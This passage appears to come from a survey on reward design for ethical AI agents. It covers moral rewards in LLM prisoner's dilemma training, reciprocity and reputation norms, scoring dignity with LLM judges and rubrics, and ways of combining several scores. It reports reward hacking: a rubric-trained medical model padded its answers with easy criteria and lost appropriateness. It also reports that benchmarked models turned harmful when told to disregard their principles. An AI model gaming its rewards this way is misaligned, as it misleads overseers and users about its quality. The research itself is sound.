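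The model was Gemma2-2b-it, an open model with about two billion parameters. Its prompt showed the payoff table and both players' last moves, with the moves labelled "action1" and "action2" and the game left unnamed. The prompt always included an instruction to get the highest possible score in points, so the deontological and utilitarian rewards trained the model to act against part of its prompt.

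The main opponent played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. In a second setting, two language models learned against each other. The researchers also tried opponents that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. Each training run lasted 1,000 episodes, with five games per episode against tit-for-tat and three against another model. The results are averages over five runs.

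The model trained on the game reward learned to defect nearly all the time against tit-for-tat. Steady cooperation would have earned more, so training seems to have credited each move with its immediate payoff and little of the later payoffs.

With the deontological reward, the model avoided defecting against a cooperator nearly 100% of the time. It also came to prefer cooperation overall, although the reward was the same for either move after the other player had defected. The utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation. With the combined reward, the model cooperated and defected about equally often but learned not to defect against cooperators, which is consistent with returning like for like. When two models learned together, the results were similar, with slightly more defection under the utilitarian and combined rewards.

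Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a moral reward could undo selfish training. They trained the model with the game reward for 500 episodes, then with the deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. The model partly unlearned its selfish strategy, but it didn't become as cooperative during training as models given a moral reward throughout. The researchers report that in later tests the retrained models played much like those trained only on a moral reward, though they fell further short of the moral standards.

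### How far the rule transferred

For these tests, the researchers gave the models new labels for the moves and four games with different payoffs. In each environment, each model played 50 games of five rounds, ten of them for each training run, against an opponent that moved at random. The researchers measured moral regret, the gap between the highest moral reward the model could have earned and what it earned.

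The deontological models had very little regret by their own rule in all the games. Unlike in training, they mostly defected after a defection. Either behaviour satisfies their rule, which doesn't specify how to respond to defection.

However, low regret is weak evidence that the models had learned a principle, because a model can satisfy this rule by always cooperating. The utilitarian models almost always cooperated, and had as little deontological regret as the models trained on the rule.

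The difficulty is clear in one of the four games, "defective coordination", where both players get 4 if both defect, 1 if both cooperate and 0 if their moves differ. Against a random opponent, always cooperating yields an average joint payoff of 1 per round, while always defecting yields 4. The utilitarian models cooperated anyway and did badly by their own standard. The deontological rule does no better here, because it forbids defecting after the opponent has just cooperated, even though defecting could help both players. A model that follows the rule in this game has carried over a habit of avoiding defection to a setting where the habit protects nobody.

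Other checks support the same conclusion. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two original labels, the selfish model appeared very moral, because it kept choosing the label that had meant defection. The new labels kept the order of the old ones, and most models coped when the researchers rearranged part of the payoff table. But when the researchers reversed both its rows and its columns, the selfish models chose cooperation as often as they had previously chosen defection, apparently because cooperation was now where defection had been. In a version about cleaning a shared flat, with no payoffs, the models' choices were closer to random but still leaned towards their training. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to establish that the moral framework generalised.

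These results matter for the wider argument for explicit moral rewards. Developers usually train language models on people's comparisons of answers, which are expensive to collect and leave the values implicit. Tennant and colleagues argue that a written reward is transparent and cheaper. Tennant points out in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, that it also gives designers more control over what they teach. The deontological rule is especially easy to apply because it requires remembering only one move, whereas the utilitarian reward requires both players' payoffs.

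The main limitation the researchers state is that someone must write the reward for a particular environment. They hope that values learned in one environment will carry over to others, but the tests with reversed tables and swapped labels give reason for caution.

Language models can learn to return both cooperation and defection. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a method called Advantage Alignment. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained model earned nearly the full cooperative payoff with copies of itself and with an opponent that always cooperated, and it defected against one that always defected.

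### Matching a partner's niceness

In a grid world, no single action is labelled "cooperate". Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore scored conduct over many steps. They trained one selfish agent, the innovator, alongside one or more imitators. Each imitator received its ordinary reward plus a term, which the researchers rescaled, based on

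−(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

where N is an agent's niceness, a running total in which older actions gradually fade.

In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand. In Coins, an agent's niceness fell by 1 when it took a coin of the other agent's colour. In Cleanup, it rose by 1 when the agent removed waste, and in Harvest, it depended on how many apples grew near the one the agent picked.

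Suppose niceness in Coins fades by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the innovator took a wrong coin five steps ago and another just now. Its niceness is −0.59 − 1 = −1.59. An imitator that has taken no wrong coins has niceness 0 and loses 1.59², or about 2.5. If it now takes one of the innovator's coins, its niceness falls to −1 and the loss shrinks to about 0.35, so the term rewards retaliation. It also penalises an imitator for being kinder than its partner, just as inequity aversion penalises an agent for being behind as well as ahead.

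A second version learned what counts as nice only from the imitator's own rewards, without labelled moves. It trained a network to make two predictions of the imitator's future return, one from the innovator's situation alone and one from the situation together with the innovator's action. The action's niceness is the second prediction minus the first. If the network predicts a return of 5 from the situation and 3.5 when the action is included, the niceness is −1.5.

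Over 100 episodes of Coins, the network gave an average score of −0.35 to taking the other agent's coin and almost exactly 0 to taking one's own coin or no coin, so it had identified the harmful action by itself.

The imitator scores its own conduct by applying the same network to its own situation and actions. This works only if both agents have the same observations, actions and payoffs. The network is also unreliable for actions that the innovator rarely takes, so the researchers added a term that kept the imitator's policy close to the innovator's. In Cleanup, that term alone did no better than selfish training, and niceness matching alone worked in only some runs.

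Groups with imitators earned more than purely selfish groups in all three games. In Coins, however, neither version matched an earlier method that switched between fully cooperative and fully selfish policies. Eccles and colleagues suggest that such sharp responses make it easier for the other agent to learn the consequences of defecting. In Cleanup, with one innovator and four imitators, the innovator periodically went to clear waste and the imitators joined in.

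The innovator had no ethical term in its reward. It behaved well because the imitators would otherwise have copied its bad behaviour within the same episode. When the researchers put several copies of a trained innovator together without imitators and continued training, cooperation quickly collapsed.

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) replaces the squared gap with a product. Its agents keep a balance of how they and a partner have affected each other's returns, and earn a reward proportional to

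balance × effect of the agent's action on the partner's return

If the partner has been helpful and the balance is 2, an action that gives the partner 1 scores 2. If the partner has been harmful and the balance is −2, an action that takes 1 from the partner also scores 2. Agents with this reward led purely selfish learners to cooperate. But the formula can reward harm, so a designer who uses it needs to be sure that the balance is accurate.

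### Reputation and the rules for judging it

Indirect reciprocity needs a rule, known as a social norm, for updating reputations. Researchers usually study these norms in the donation game, where a donor decides whether to pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. An observer then labels the donor good or bad. The table shows four well-known norms as defined in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024).

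| Norm | Give to good | Refuse good | Give to bad | Refuse bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) classifies Image Scoring as a first-order norm because the observer needs to see only the donor's action. The other three are second-order norms, which also require the observer to know the recipient's reputation. Third-order norms further require the donor's earlier reputation.

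Simple Standing closely resembles the deontological rule, but uses the recipient's reputation instead of their last move. The only wrong is refusing to give to someone with a good reputation. Under Stern Judging, giving to someone with a bad reputation is also wrong, so the rule covers both halves of reciprocity.

Smit and Santos asked which norms would sustain cooperation that was also fair between two groups, one of which made up 90% of the population. A norm could have different rules for judging dealings within a group and dealings between groups, which gave 256 possible norms. They measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. In their model, b was five times c, donors who meant to give failed 1% of the time, and observers assigned the wrong label 1% of the time.

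They first looked for stable combinations, in which a few agents could not do better by changing strategy. The norms with the highest levels of both cooperation and fairness all used Simple Standing or Stern Judging within groups, and one or the other between groups. Image Scoring within groups led to a complete breakdown of cooperation. Its weakness, shown in the last column of the table, is that anyone who refuses to cooperate with a bad agent becomes bad too. Norms that treated the groups differently could still produce fair cooperation if the agents ignored group membership.

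Smit and Santos then replaced this analysis with 50 Q-learners, 45 of them in the larger group. Even when b was ten times c, the learners did not consistently reach the fair and cooperative outcome under some norms that the analysis had favoured. Results under Stern Judging were only slightly worse, and they infer that learners need a strict norm. When the benefit was smaller, success depended heavily on how many agents started with a cooperative strategy.

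Other studies differ on how much help learners need. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which Q-learners with public reputations did not learn to cooperate from scratch. They needed either some agents with fixed strategies or an added bonus. By contrast, in the simulations in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents that began by always defecting could learn each of eight cooperative strategies. When reputations are almost always visible, those strategies are stable if the discount factor γ is above c/b, or 0.2 when b is five times c. The set-ups differ, so these results don't settle how often cooperation would emerge in a new environment.

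In Smit and Santos's model, reputation is not part of an agent's reward. It matters only because it changes how others treat the agent later. A designer could instead add a point to P whenever an action would earn a good reputation. That would give the agent an immediate reason to follow the norm, even if no other agent followed it.

### Six rounds after one mistake

Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating, and in round 1 player A defects by mistake.

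| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 4, 0 |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | 0, 4 |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | 4, 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0, 4 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 4, 0 |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0, 4 |

Each player earns 12 over the six rounds instead of 18, and the alternation continues until someone makes another mistake. If the next mistake is also a defection, both players defect from then on and earn 1 per round.

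A direct reciprocity score that gives +1 for copying the partner's last move would give both players +1 in every round from round 2 onwards. The deontological rule would record one violation, in round 1, because every later defection responds to a defection. Neither score reflects the third of the payoff the players are losing.

Reputations can stop the cycle if justified retaliation doesn't damage a player's reputation. Suppose each player cooperates with a good partner and defects against a bad one, under Simple Standing or Stern Judging. A's mistake gives A a bad reputation. B keeps a good reputation after defecting in round 2, and A regains one by cooperating in that round. Both cooperate from round 3, so each earns 16 over the six rounds. Under Image Scoring, B's retaliation gives B a bad reputation, and the alternation continues.

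This repair depends on both players agreeing about who is good. Smit and Santos assume public reputations that everyone shares, and cite earlier work in which private information can hinder cooperation.

### Favours at someone else's expense

Two officials who steer contracts to each other's firms reciprocate perfectly, even if a third firm offered better terms. A score that compares only what they did for each other would reward the arrangement. The deontological rule would also allow it, because neither official defects against the other.

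The same thing can happen between groups. Some of the norms Smit and Santos examined sustain a state in which the majority cooperates only with its own members and the minority always defects. If 90% of agents belong to the majority and they all cooperate with one another, about 81% of random encounters are cooperative. The minority receives nothing, so fairness is 0. A high rate of reciprocal cooperation can hide the exclusion of a whole group, so a designer needs a fairness score that covers everyone affected.

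### A partner who can never repay

Suppose a partner can receive help but never give any. Its niceness is always 0. Under the squared-gap formula, an agent whose help raises its own niceness to 1 loses 1, so it scores best by doing nothing. The deontological rule doesn't protect this partner either, because it applies only after a cooperative move, which the partner cannot make. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that their learned niceness score does not apply to asymmetric games, and suggest that indirect reciprocity may work better there.

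Indirect reciprocity can give an agent a reason to help someone who will never repay, since observers may reward the helper later. But if observers treat inability to give as refusal, the recipient soon gets a bad reputation. Under Stern Judging, anyone who then helps the recipient gets one too. Under Simple Standing, agents can either help or refuse the recipient without losing their good reputation. Stern Judging's strictness, which seems to help learning agents cooperate, can therefore discourage charity.

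A designer could reward kindness unconditionally. In their 2023 experiments, Tennant and colleagues included an agent that earned 5 whenever it cooperated, whatever its opponent had done. It always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, and the selfish agent exploited it in every run. A scorer meant to protect partners who can't repay, but not reward those who choose not to, would need information about what each partner was able to do, which a record of past moves doesn't contain.

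## Scoring dignity and other criteria that need a judge

Fairness and reciprocity scores are based on records of payoffs and moves. Those records don't show whether a reply humiliated somebody, so a person or a language model has to read the reply and judge it. A designer who wants to score dignity or respect also faces an objection to scoring them at all.

### Price and dignity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguished between things that have a price, which can be replaced by an equivalent, and things that have dignity, which are above all price and have no equivalent. Kant thought that persons have dignity because they are capable of morality.

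A weighted score seems to give dignity an equivalent in task points. Suppose the dignity score D falls by 1 whenever the agent humiliates someone, and its weight is 5. Humiliating a customer then lowers the reward by 5 points, so an agent that can earn 6 extra points for the task by doing so gets a higher total. With a weight of 500, the agent would need more than 500 extra points, but a large enough task reward would still outweigh the humiliation.

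One reply is that the score tracks disrespectful acts and does not put a price on people. A court that awards someone 5,000 dollars for an insult does not declare that the person is worth that much. On Kant's view, humiliating a person also does not reduce their dignity, so D can only measure whether the agent respected it.

This reply works for measurement, because a tester who counts humiliating replies and reports the count separately hasn't traded them off against anything. It is less convincing for training, which uses only the total reward. The law forbids an insult as well as requiring payment for it, whereas the reward only subtracts a penalty, so the agent can still gain by insulting someone if the task reward is large enough. A designer can make the penalty larger than any reward the task could give, or treat dignity as a constraint instead of including it in the total. Both methods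 still need a judge that can reliably recognise disrespect.

### What current scores measure

Several benchmarks and scales use the words "dignity" or "respect", but measure quite different things. HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, includes "protecting dignity and safety" among its eight principles. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that HumaneBench's makers tested 15 language models on 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. All 15 models behaved acceptably on most criteria by default, but more than two-thirds became actively harmful when told to disregard the principles. Rumage gives no figure for how well the scoring matches human judgement.

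*Dual Optimal* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "dignity" for a quality of the model itself. Its Dignity score averages trustworthiness and resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A separate score measures empathy, so a model could do well on Dignity while being cold or contemptuous.

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) gives each model an Elo rating for respect and 15 other values. Elo ratings predict how often one competitor beats another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had a rating of 1137 for privacy and 1080 for respect. On the standard chess scale, this means the model would choose privacy over respect in about 58% of conflicts between them. Respect rated second of the 16 values, so the model would usually choose it over any value except privacy. The ratings rank the values but don't measure how much of one is worth giving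 up for another.

Outside AI, the Dignity Index rates speech from 1 (contempt) to 8 (dignity). Planet Word's *From the Founder* describes an audience using it to rate statements by public figures. Ethics Alarms' *What Do We Make Of “The Dignity Index”?* (2025) questions the claim that people saw the index as reliable and fair, because it is unclear who those people were.

The research organisation IDinsight instead asked people how others had treated them. Its survey of 717 people in the United States, Morocco and China covered dealings with medical staff, financial services and police. Respondents answered five questions about whether they felt respected, valued, supported, listened to and treated with dignity. Answers to the five questions were highly consistent (an alpha of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum). This suggests that the questions measure a single thing, but it doesn't show that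 an outside judge could have predicted the answers from a transcript.

### From a principle to a reward

To train on a principle such as respect, designers usually break it into written criteria and have people or a language model judge the system's output against each one. They then combine the verdicts into a single score for training.

*When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) scores advice about care practices that deliberately mislead people with dementia, but does not use the scores for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it addresses the deception, recommends honest alternatives first and puts the affected person's wellbeing first. Each criterion met adds one point, so an answer can score 6 out of 7 while ignoring the person's wellbeing.

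In 2022, DeepMind researchers wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a dialogue agent. They asked people to try to make Sparrow break the rules, and trained a model on people's verdicts to estimate whether a reply broke one. They then trained Sparrow using this estimate and a score learned from people's preferences between replies.

In OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, a language model did the judging. It checked whether short statements about each reply were true, such as that the reply contained an apology or was judgmental towards the user. OpenAI used a formula with fitted weights to turn the results into a reward, which it added to a score learned from preferences.

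In 2025 and 2026, many researchers adopted rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a judge to score separately. Each prompt often has its own rubric, with a weight for each criterion and negative weights for faults. The standard formula is

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria marked true) / (sum of the positive weights)

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. Suppose three good features have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a fault has a weight of −4. An answer with the first two features and the fault earns (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4. In a common training method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

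### How far judges agree with people

Raw agreement between a judge and a person can mislead when most replies are fine. If two judges each call 90% of replies respectful at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two judges actually agree on 91% of replies, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

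The table compares language-model judges with people on four subjects related to respect or rule-following. The politeness figures come from *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), the human rights figure from *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), the incivility figure from *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) and the compliance figure from *AIReg-Bench* (2025).

| Subject | People | Kappa |
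|---|---|---|
| Politeness of rewritten messages | Two researchers, where they agreed | 0.88 |
| Politeness of feedback on performances | Annotators who knew the speaker's real opinion | 0.59 |
| Advice on human rights in everyday situations | Annotators from the region | 0.81 |
| Political incivility | Four trained coders | 0.74 |
| Compliance with the EU's AI Act | Median of human experts | 0.62 (weakest of ten models) |

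The highest figure covers only the 43 of 52 messages on which both researchers agreed, so it leaves out the difficult cases. The human rights figure may also be too high, because the researchers revised the rubric over several rounds until the judge agreed with the annotators.

The lowest figure shows what a judge can miss by reading only the text. In the feedback data, the annotators knew how the speaker had privately rated the performance, so "It was interesting" counted as veiled criticism if the private rating was 0 out of 3. The judge recognised only 1 of 14 such remarks. Insults can be just as indirect, so a judge that doesn't know the background may overlook disrespect that the people involved would notice at once.

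How much people agree with each other limits what a judge can achieve. On incivility, two human coders reached a kappa of 0.77, so a judge at 0.74 was nearly as consistent. On limits to human rights, people agreed only slightly more than chance. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), four graduate students rated 20 scenarios on a five-point scale. Pairs of ratings matched exactly 21% of the time and were within one point 60% of the time, compared with 20% and 52% for ratings picked at random. A model trained on a judge's verdicts in such cases would learn one side of a question that people haven't settled.

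A judge's scores tend to match people's scores more closely when the criteria are specific. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), the correlation between the two rose from 0.81 for broad concepts to 0.96 for narrow, well-defined ones. Some criteria remain difficult even for trained readers. In *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*, human coders agreed on the rationality of 70% of online comments, but their agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.23, compared with 0.67 for incivility. A designer who replaces "respectful" with "uses no insults" will probably get more consistent verdicts, but they will cover only part of what "respectful" means.

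Judges also differ in how strict they are, and some models in *AIReg-Bench* gave higher compliance scores than the experts did. Wang and colleagues corrected for strictness with a statistical model from educational testing:

log-odds of a pass = quality of the answer − strictness of the judge − difficulty of the criterion − complexity of the question

Suppose an answer has a quality of 2 and the last two terms are zero. A judge with strictness 0 passes it 88% of the time, and a judge with strictness 1 passes it 73%. The correction changed the ranking of the five models. For example, Mistral-Large-3 fell from second to fourth on the Dignity score. But a correction like this cannot remove an error that all the judges share.

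### Why the cheapest criteria win

Even a reliable judge can produce a bad reward if the designer combines its verdicts badly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this with medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the standard rubric formula, with about 20 to 30 criteria per question, then measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage is the share of detailed, question-specific criteria that an answer meets, and is a proxy for what training rewards. Appropriateness is based on criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly states the need for emergency care.

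Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

The researchers attribute this to giving every criterion equal weight. Deciding whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks. Reminding the patient to drink water takes almost none, yet it can add just as much to the score. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that makes the right referral and meets three other criteria scores 0.4, while one that misses the referral but includes seven easy reminders scores 0.7.

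The researchers tested this incentive before training. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate what trained models do, and recorded the change in reward on a 100-point scale. The last column shows the results for their remedy, ProRubric.

| Edit | Standard sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | −3.8 |
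| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the standard sum, deleting the most important advice lowers the score by less than a point, while mentioning one more item raises it by seven. The needless test doesn't lower the score because no criterion penalises it. The paraphrase shows how much the judge's scores change when the content stays the same, so the smallest differences in the table mean little.

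A rubric for respect could fail in the same way. Using a person's name, thanking them and acknowledging their feelings are easier than giving them bad news without humiliating them. If each criterion carries the same weight, a response that humiliates someone can make up the lost points with a few courtesies. The researchers did not test a rubric for respect, and the effect they measured varied by subject. On a shared set of general criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing.

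Some ethical benchmarks already count reasons. *D2VBench* (2026) scores answers to everyday value dilemmas by how many reasons they cover from a prepared list. A model trained on that score would be rewarded for listing more reasons, whether or not it weighed them well.

### Making criteria hold together

ProRubric sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's full weight if it meets every criterion in the group, and nothing otherwise. It also loses all credit for a group if it triggers that group's failure clause, for example by delaying urgent care. A language model does the sorting once, before training.

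Suppose a group has five criteria with a weight of 1 each, and the model has a 10% chance of meeting the other four together. Under the standard sum, adding an easy reminder that meets the fifth earns 1. Under group scoring, it earns 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 on average. If the answer already meets the other four, meeting the fifth earns 5. The reward now favours finishing a group over collecting easy points from several.

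The table shows the main results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs for each trained version.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Standard sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Standard sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Standard sum, critical criteria weighted three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 |
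| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers barely helped, so length was not the main cause. Giving the critical criteria heavier weights did not help either, although the researchers also removed the credit for formatting and duplicate criteria. Only 13.5% of the criteria were critical, so if all criteria had started with equal weights, the ordinary ones would still have made up about 60% of the total weight after the change.

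In medicine, a judge that read the whole list and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric. This suggests that scoring each criterion alone and adding up the results causes the damage, and that strict grouping is only one way to avoid it. In science, however, a single overall score recovered little of the loss, and ProRubric did better.

ProRubric still left the model well below its untrained level of appropriateness. Points from different groups still add up, so adding material can still raise the score, and ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's. For dignity, this means that no number of courtesies can make up for a humiliation within the same group, which is closer to Kant's view, but points from other groups still can.

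The researchers also added one criterion to every rubric, for a direct answer that stayed in scope and suited the user. This raised appropriateness to 34.2 with the standard sum and 43.1 with ProRubric. They don't count it as part of their method because it is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria.

The highest appropriateness score, 66.3, came from a model trained to imitate existing answers, each the best of six by rubric score, without any rubric reward in its own training. This training lowered the model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions by about 5 points, and lowered the larger Qwen3-8B's score by 12.

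The direction of the medical result is more certain than its size, which depends on the judge. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, measured a 28-point fall in appropriateness, while a judge from the same family as the one used in training measured a fall of 8 points. On a separate set of physicians' verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with individual physicians, against 0.65 for the average physician. In comparisons of whole medical answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also preferred the untrained model in 66% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

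### Rewarding moral reasoning

Some designers want to reward the reasoning behind a choice as well as the choice. *MoralReason* tried this with three ethical theories: utilitarianism (which outcome does the most good), deontology (what duties apply) and virtue ethics (what an action shows about the agent's character). The researchers started from 680 dilemmas on which people disagree, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma under each theory and picked an action, and the researchers treated its choices as the correct answers. In one dilemma, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer is to kill the enemy, and the answer under the other two theories is to refuse.

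The researchers then trained three copies of Qwen3-4B, one for each theory, on 119 dilemmas where the theories disagreed. The reward had two parts:

- The choice earned 3 if it matched the theory and lost 1 if it did not. An unclear choice lost 3.
- The reasoning earned 0.3 for each word it contained from a list associated with the theory, up to a total of 2.

A wrong choice with all the listed words scores −1 + 2 = 1, and a right choice with none of them scores 3, so vocabulary alone can't make a wrong choice outscore a right one. But between two answers with the same choice, the one with more of the listed words scores higher even if its argument makes no sense, because the reward doesn't check whether the reasoning supports the choice.

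The researchers tested each model on 50 new dilemmas, with no mention of any theory in the prompt. The table shows how strongly each model favoured its target theory.

| Target theory | Before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The researchers calculated how often the model's choices matched each theory, then applied a formula that exaggerates the differences and makes the three scores add up to 1, so the scores are not percentages of correct choices. With a moderate setting for that formula, match rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 would become roughly 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, which is close to the model's scores before training. The researchers also reported the best score on the test dilemmas from any point in training, which favours scores that were high by chance. The deontological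 score peaked halfway through training and then declined.

The virtue score was highest at the start, at 0.586, and fell during training. The researchers suggest that the model already leaned towards virtue ethics, so training could add little. This may explain why the score did not rise, but not why it fell, and a score of 0.586 left room for improvement. The experiment shows that a reward can shift a model's choices towards utilitarian or deontological answers on new dilemmas of the same kind, but not that the model reasons in those ways.

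### Written criteria or learned preferences

The main alternative to written criteria is to learn a score from people's choices between pairs of answers. Training fits a reward model so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 70% of people prefer answer A, its score should be about 0.85 higher than B's. Nobody has to say why they prefer it.

People can judge an answer as a whole, which helps when a quality is hard to describe. For example, they can notice a patronising tone that no rule mentions. In the medical experiment, judges that compared whole answers without a rubric detected a decline that the coverage score did not reflect, although these judges were language models, not people.

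The drawback is that a single score hides disagreement. Suppose 70% of people prefer a reply with a joke in it, and the other 30% find the joke degrading because it is about them. The reward model learns only that the joke raises the score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that learned scores also reward surface features people tend to approve of, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, and that training then exaggerates those features.

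Written criteria have the transparency and lower cost that Tennant and colleagues claim for written rewards. A designer can see which criterion an answer failed and show the criteria to the people they affect. Written criteria can also protect a minority explicitly. For example, a rule can forbid jokes about a person's disability even if most raters enjoy them. But the rules cover only what their writers thought of, and a language model that applies them has blind spots of its own, which the trained model can learn to exploit.

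Designers can combine written rules for known failings with a preference score for everything else, as DeepMind and OpenAI did. But if they simply add the two scores, a high preference score can outweigh the penalty for breaking a rule.

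## Combining the scores into one reward

Scalarisation means turning several scores into one number. The weighted sum in the composite reward is its simplest form, and it lets a high score on one term make up for a low score on another.

### Weights as exchange rates

A weight sets how many task points one unit of a score is worth. Suppose the fairness score F runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 5. Raising F from 0.4 to 0.8 is then worth 5 × 0.4 = 2 task points, so training favours this improvement if it lowers the task score by 1 point but not if it lowers it by 3. If reciprocity has a weight of 2, the designer has also decided, perhaps without noticing, that one unit of fairness is worth 2.5 units of reciprocity.

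The exchange rate between F and task points depends on the units of F. If someone starts recording F as a percentage, an improvement from 0.4 to 0.8 becomes one from 40 to 80, and with a weight of 5 it is worth 200 task points instead of 2. Changing the unit has the same effect as raising the weight from 5 to 500. To keep the original trade, the designer would have to cut the weight to 0.05.

A term's weight alone is a poor guide to how much the term will influence training. If every policy the agent tries scores between 0.70 and 0.72 on fairness, fairness can change the reward by at most 0.1 between policies, even with a weight of 5.

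The zero point also matters when episodes can vary in length. If F ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, an agent scored at every step would get 5 extra points per step and could gain by dragging the task out.

### A policy that no weights can select

Some policies lose under a weighted sum whatever the weights are. Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies:

| Policy | Task | Fairness | Sum with weights of 0.5 | Product | Minimum |
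|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

If the task has weight w and fairness has weight 1 − w, the selfish policy scores 10w, the generous one scores 10(1 − w), and the balanced one always scores 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the lopsided policies always scores at least 5. A designer who wants the balanced policy therefore can't get it by tuning the weights.

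On a graph of task against fairness, the balanced policy lies below the straight line between the two lopsided policies, which passes through (5, 5). A weighted sum can select only policies on the outer edge of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that encloses all the options. If the balanced policy scored (6, 6), it would lie on that edge and win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

The product and the minimum both select the balanced policy at (4, 4), but both have weaknesses. Changing the units of one score doesn't affect which policy has the highest product, but moving the zero point can. If the designer adds 10 to every score, the products become 200, 200 and 196, and the balanced policy loses. The constant researchers add to avoid negative payoffs can therefore change the result. The minimum makes sense only if the scores are on comparable scales. Otherwise, the score with the smaller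 numbers usually decides the outcome alone.

The agent could also toss a coin before each episode to choose between the selfish and the generous policy. Its average scores would be (5, 5), which beats the balanced policy on both scores. A designer who cares only about long-run averages therefore loses nothing by using a weighted sum here. But every episode would be lopsided, and if each one involved different people, half of them would meet an agent with a fairness score of 0.

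If the reward is a product of the scores, it depends on whether the designer averages before or after multiplying. Averaging each score across episodes and then multiplying gives the coin toss 25 and the balanced policy 16. Multiplying within each episode and then averaging gives the coin toss 0 and the balanced policy 16. The designer therefore has to decide whether fairness should hold on average or in every episode.

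### When one score varies more than the rest

The problem of units is easy to miss in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method mentioned earlier that trains a language model by comparing several answers to the same prompt. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training favours answers with a positive advantage. A designer with several scores usually adds them up before applying this formula.

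*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) showed that when scores are added together, the one that varies most within the group has the most influence on the advantage. If the scores are uncorrelated, the correlation between one score and the advantage is that score's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first score has little effect on training.

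Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each score separately, then adds the results. The table compares the two methods on four answers, with task scores of 0 or 10 and fairness scores of 0 or 1.

| Answer | Task | Fairness | Advantage: add, then normalise | Advantage: normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
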